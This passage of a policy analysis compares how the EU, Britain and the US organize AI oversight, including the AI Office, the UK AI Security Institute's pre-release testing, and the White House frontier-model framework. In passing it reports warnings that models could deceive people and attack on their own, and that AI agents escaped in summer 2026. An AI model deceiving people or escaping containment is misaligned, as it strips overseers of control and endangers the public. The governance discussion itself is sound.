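The garden robot is machinery, which the Omnibus moved out of the Act's main rules for high-risk AI. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into EU machinery law by August 2028. If the software that distinguishes a weed from a bare foot counts as high-risk, the manufacturer would have to satisfy one set of safety rules instead of two. The robot's camera would still fall under data protection law.

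In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The AI Office supervises ChatGPT and the models behind it, while the Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act examine ChatGPT's effects on users, elections and public safety. To reduce duplication, the Omnibus makes the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point.

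However, officials may use information they obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies' right to know what an investigation is about. But if two teams in the same institution were investigating the same OpenAI chatbot, one might need the company's permission to use the other's evidence.

The two laws work together better on the ban on undressing apps. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the platform law to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. The AI Act applies to the apps' makers, while the platform law applies to the app stores and search engines where users find them.

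### How much to centralize

The Omnibus gave the Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The case for this is strong, because otherwise 27 national regulators could each reach a different view of the same chatbot, and few of them could hire people able to test it.

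The main objection to the Office is that it knows little about particular fields. Lawmakers accepted this in part by leaving several areas to national authorities, including AI in regulated products, law enforcement, border control, courts and some financial services (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). If a model developer also sold a tool for assessing visa applicants, a national authority would supervise the tool and the Office would supervise the model. If the tool gave biased answers, each could suspect that the fault lay in the part the other supervised.

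A national regulator can ask the Office to act against a system that only the Office supervises. Within four months, the Office must either say that it will act or explain why it won't. This comply-or-explain duty is stronger than the one OIRA's advisers proposed for overdue reviews, because it is in the law. It doesn't let the national regulator act if the Office refuses.

The other objections are about capacity and independence. Benifei supports central enforcement but wants the Commission to guarantee the Office "operational independence", political backing and more technical staff. Moving more AI systems from national regulators to Brussels would improve coherence only if the Office had the staff to examine them. It would also give more decisions to commissioners whom a foreign government can threaten with tariffs, whereas a national regulator with legal independence might be harder to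 pressure.

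## Central government AI teams in London and Washington

The EU put its AI specialists in an office that can fine developers. Britain and the United States have small government teams that can test advanced models only with the developers' permission. In 2026 both governments moved these teams closer to the head of government.

### Help for Britain's regulators

In March 2023 the British government published a policy paper that rejected creating a new AI regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. Ministers accepted that this could produce gaps and contradictions, so they promised that central officials would monitor risks across the economy, check whether the principles worked and help regulators coordinate. In the garden robot example, these officials should have noticed that nobody checked the software that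 distinguishes weeds from bare feet.

The promise became the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that began compiling a register of AI risks. In February 2024 the government also offered regulators £10 million to build up their skills, or about £830,000 each if split equally among a dozen. It asked the main regulators to explain by the end of April how they would apply the principles. The risk team could only ask regulators to cooperate. The 2023 paper had suggested a possible legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but Parliament never passed one.

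The UK government gave ten times as much money to testing AI models. In 2023 it put £100 million into a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute that November.

### The AI Security Institute

Developers give the UK AI Security Institute access to some models before release. Its staff try to make the models do dangerous things, such as breaking into computers or helping to build a weapon, and tell the developer what they find. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and paid salaries of up to £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn. It hired several of its leaders from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI.

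The institute seems good at its job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that the safety documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by its American counterpart. These documents aren't a complete record, because the companies decide what goes into them, but a company has little reason to credit a government tester with discoveries the tester didn't make.

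In February 2025 the government narrowed the institute's remit and renamed it the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also reported an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Bias therefore stayed with the existing regulators, who had the £10 million.

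The institute has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand a model, delay a release or make a company fix a flaw. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, but he did neither.

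By October 2026 the government sounded less interested in legislating. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law, because developers who train on unlicensed material risk a lawsuit but training itself is not banned. The argument also does not address the main problem, since American companies train most of the models that worry the institute in the United States.

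### The 2026 reorganization

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department in his first week, less than three and a half years after Rishi Sunak created it. Ministers said they wanted every department to take responsibility for technology. On July 24 the government announced a new AI Taskforce, described in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister, while the taskforce reports to Narayan and the head of the civil service. The taskforce sits in a new department, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and the AI Security Institute moved there too.

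Ministers modeled the taskforce on the one that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, which Vallance helped lead. The vaccine taskforce had one urgent job, and everyone could see whether the vaccines had arrived. The new one must direct the whole national AI strategy, spread AI through public services and promote growth. Its announced remit includes no duty to support regulators or look for gaps between them, which the central functions promised in 2023 were meant to do. The announcement does not mention the old risk team.

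AI policy ended up in several places. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, and Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describe the division:

| Department | What it received |
|---|---|
| Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | AI Security Institute, AI Taskforce, use of AI in the civil service |
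| Business department | AI growth, investment and infrastructure |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Cybersecurity, digital government, the government's AI incubator |
| Prime minister's office and Treasury, jointly | AI Economics Institute |

Narayan works in two of these departments. Ball doubts that the minister nominally in charge of AI would oversee much of it day to day.

The change set back the government's ordinary work by at least two months. On September 11, seven weeks after the taskforce's launch, ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department and that some staff did not know where they would work. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Rachel Coldicutt, another consultant, said people in technology policy would have to speak to three times as many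 officials as before and rebuild their relationships. The ministers did not say how many staff were affected, so it is hard to say how much expertise the government lost.

The institute, at least, kept working, and by early August it had published test results and warned that leading models could deceive people and carry out attacks on their own in ways it had not seen before.

### The attack on the benefits system

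The institute was not the only body giving warnings. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast in early November that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Later that month an attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The dates come mainly from LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*, IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) and Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*:

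| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By August 4 | The institute publishes its warning about deception and attacks |
| November 3 | The National Cyber Security Centre publishes its forecast |
| November 26, evening | The disruption at the Department for Work and Pensions begins |
| November 27 | The department announces it |
| November 28 | The department says it is investigating a cyberattack |
| November 28–29 | The institute's letter reaches the prime minister |
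| November 30 | Burnham reads parts of the letter to MPs and announces the government's response |

The government responded four days after the attack and within about two days of the letter. Burnham ordered an investigation, an expert review at the department and a rapid check of cyber defenses across government. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. The department brought in 600 extra staff to answer telephones.

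That is fast, but none of it binds a developer or a regulator. By the end of November, nearly four months after the institute's summer tests, no binding act had followed.

The letter and the attack also concerned different dangers. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. From what has been said publicly, the attack involved criminals or spies using AI against a government website. Burnham based that view on the speed and nature of the activity, not on a finished forensic investigation. The National Cyber Security Centre said of similar recent attacks that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of ordinary hackers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Better-maintained government computers would help against such attacks but would do nothing about models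 that build their successors. The proposed international agreement addresses the letter's subject, and leaders will not discuss it at the G20 summit until November 2027.

Moving the institute closer to the prime minister may have helped. He read its letter aloud in Parliament within days, which few technical teams inside a ministry could expect. But the institute had been in his department for four months by then. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. It also quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that it took an attack and a letter to get his attention.

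### The White House process

The American process began after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, the process would run roughly like this:

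1. A developer asks the government whether its new model is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
2. If the model is covered, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with anyone else outside the company.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
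4. The developer releases the model to the public.

The 30-day limit applies only to the second step. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have the model to themselves, so the public release could come much more than 30 days after the government first sees the model.

The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency formally lead the design, but in practice nobody had clear charge of it. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a closed meeting at the White House on August 4, when officials showed the finished framework to more than ten companies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shared the lead. Government advisers told the companies that the tests would cover only closed models and that, for now, models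 anyone can download would be exempt.

### Voluntary, with a threat

The order has almost no legal force over companies, which can refuse to take part without breaking any rule. It rules out any mandatory license or approval for releasing a model, and Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without an existing or new statute.

Events in June made refusal look unwise. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for 19 days. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the release. Officials allowed a general release about 12 days later.

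The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank that opposes the administration on most subjects, but OpenAI's statement on GPT-5.6 supports its conclusion in that case. The Anthropic case is different because the government used a national security power, not one from the new framework, and the center concedes that this may have been legitimate. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties questioned the action's legal basis and that a legal technology company filed a lawsuit. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

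### What is not public

The White House did not publish the framework, and it was still secret in mid-October. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, list much of what outsiders cannot find out:

- how much hacking ability makes a model "covered"
- when the 30 days start, whether officials can extend them, and what happens when they run out
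- how officials chose the roughly 100 organizations that already have early access
- how a developer can challenge a decision
- what the public will learn about which models the government has tested, and with what result
- whether developers may still share unreleased models with foreign governments

The last item matters in London. Britain's institute depends on early access to American models, and a secret American document could restrict it.

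Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, defends the secrecy in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. He argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there is no secret safety standard to publish. He says the tests mainly give the government a head start on what new models can do in cyberattacks and defense, which any government would keep to itself. That is a good reason to hide the tests, but not the deadlines or the right to appeal. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long published technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping the government's methods of assessment classified.

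Five Democratic senators asked the administration on August 3 for an unclassified account of its policy. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that customers who feared sudden shutdowns might switch to Chinese models, and said a proper process would require a law.

### The American testing center

The US already had a team that did this kind of testing. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and in 2026 renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. The center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 that give it access to major new models before and after release (Congressional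 Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Transformer rates its technical staff among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

The center has much less money than its British counterpart. It receives \$10 million a year, and Transformer also counts \$5 million from this year's half of a government loan. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that \$15 million total, or a little under \$90 million, and its staff at more than three times the center's.

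It also had a bad year:

- **April:** The White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started.
- **May:** Officials had the center take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- **June:** Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story.
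- **July:** Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the standards institute took over as acting director (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).
- **October:** The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

The order gives the center no role of its own and only requires the departments in charge of the framework to consult the commerce secretary through the standards institute. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but Transformer reports that its results had little influence on the decision. Bessent, Lutnick, the president's chief of staff and others with access to the president debated the decision among themselves. The center had expertise but lacked the prestige and authority that Breyer wanted experts to have in order to get results.

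Moving the center's leaders into the White House might fix this. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that an official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring them closer to where decisions are made. But the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* describes a worry that officials could alter or bury the center's findings to please the technology industry. Both could happen, because an analyst in the White House is more likely to be listened to but also more likely to learn what answer the president wants.

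In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the center's funding to \$20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of the standards institute. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department, which now houses it, exists to promote economic growth, and that goal might conflict with safety.

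### Dependence on the companies

Information capture is a risk in both capitals, as it is in Brussels. The British institute is more vulnerable to losing access, because a developer that disliked its findings could legally stop cooperating. There is no public sign that this has happened. Since the export controls of June, American developers have had more to fear from refusing to cooperate. The American government therefore depends less on the companies' goodwill, but it now relies on a threat whose limits nobody has published.

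Hiring from the AI industry brings the same trade-off as on Britain's Financial Policy Committee, where former financiers offer inside knowledge but may share the finance industry's assumptions. The White House's removal of Burns shows a different problem. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, the company he came from, which would make it a case of political control rather than capture.

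The companies have lobbied for stronger testers. OpenAI asked the government to give the American center more money and responsibility. This could mean that the center is lenient, or equally that OpenAI would rather deal with engineers who publish their reasoning than with security officials who don't. The public record is not enough to tell which, though the center's published work, when there was any, did not seem to flatter the companies.

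Secrecy is a bigger problem in Washington. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left out developers of open models when they previewed it. A large company that has read the rules can plan its next model and release schedule around them, which gives it an advantage over small rivals that have to guess what the rules require. The exemption for open models partly offsets this, but the government could withdraw it. Without the drafts or a record of what the companies requested, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework amounts to capture.

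The British institute publishes research, including last summer's warning, while the American center no longer does. But the British government has not published the detailed terms on which developers hand over unreleased models.

Each government claims some safeguards. The American order requires protection against leaks, insider threats and theft of intellectual property, which protects developers rather than the public. Its classified tests are a better safeguard than they might seem, because officials with their own measurements do not have to accept a company's. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the order for building a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous. The British government points to the institute's work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defense scientists, and to its clear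 accountability to the prime minister. None of that would stop a prime minister who wanted investment from asking the institute to soften its findings.

### Is voluntary access quicker than law?

The main defense of voluntary arrangements is speed. Biden's officials used it in 2023 when they asked companies for pledges, arguing that federal rules could not keep up with new models. Trump took the same approach on September 29, 2026, when six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said the companies were "really going to be policing each other."

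The defense of central teams is right about access. The White House wrote its framework in about two months, while the EU's AI Office could not enforce the duties on model developers until two years after its law took effect. Britain's institute was testing models before the EU passed that law.

It is weaker on what happens after a test. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that the companies' own early-warning systems did not prevent AI agents from escaping in the summer of 2026, and that the companies discovered almost every escape afterward. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that his colleagues knew at the time that pledges would not be enough. The Associated Press adds that the administration has not said how it will check whether companies keep the new pledges.

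The quickest binding act in either country relied on an existing law. In June, export controls took Anthropic's models away from the public under a power Congress had already given the Commerce Department. A statute need not be slower than a promise, because a government that passes a general power in advance can use it within days, provided that it also settles who may use it, for how long, and how a company can appeal. The June controls had no agreed process for AI models, and the government reversed them within three weeks.

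### One national body or many regulators

On August 26, 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published an essay calling on countries to create national bodies that can set AI priorities across government. Howse (2026), in *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model*, summarizes his argument that because each regulator looks after its own sector, all of them may miss a risk that crosses several. For example, a model that can hack could attack a hospital, a bank and a benefits office, and the health, finance and data regulators would each see one part of the problem. Gates also wanted leaders to consider an international organization for risks that cross borders.

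In September, a British parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first. If a bill did come, it could give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models and some independence from ministers, both of which Kyle promised in 2024. Decisions about medical devices and lending could stay with the regulators who understand them.

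The White House, by contrast, has told Congress not to create new bodies to regulate AI and to rely on existing regulators with expertise in their fields and on industry-led standards, according to Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, argued in September that consumer-protection and product-liability law could already deal with harm from AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). This argument is convincing for most uses of AI. Health regulators, for example, understand the harm done when a hospital misdiagnoses patients with an AI system. The argument is much less convincing for a model that escapes from a test, since the harm can spread before anyone has a product to complain about or a defendant to sue.

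Clayton compared AI to aviation, saying the government had promoted both flying and safety at the same time. The history of the US aviation regulator offers little reassurance, because Congress removed its duty to promote air travel in 1996, after a fatal crash raised doubts about whether one agency could do both jobs.

Even so, the administration has created its own coordinating body. In early October Trump put Clayton in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and how the government should respond. Its vice chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and its members include Bessent and the vice president, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The force is close in form to what Gates wanted, but its charter leaves industry as the main manager of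 risk, and before he started, Clayton had rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that Bessent called some warnings from AI leaders alarmist. The force can extend its work or hand it to an agency, so it may become permanent.

Ministers have to follow the decisions of Burnham's Cabinet committee, so unlike the taskforce he created in July, it can settle arguments among the departments that now share AI policy. It cannot give orders to independent regulators such as Ofcom or the Information Commissioner's Office. For them, the government would still need the legal duty it first suggested in 2023.
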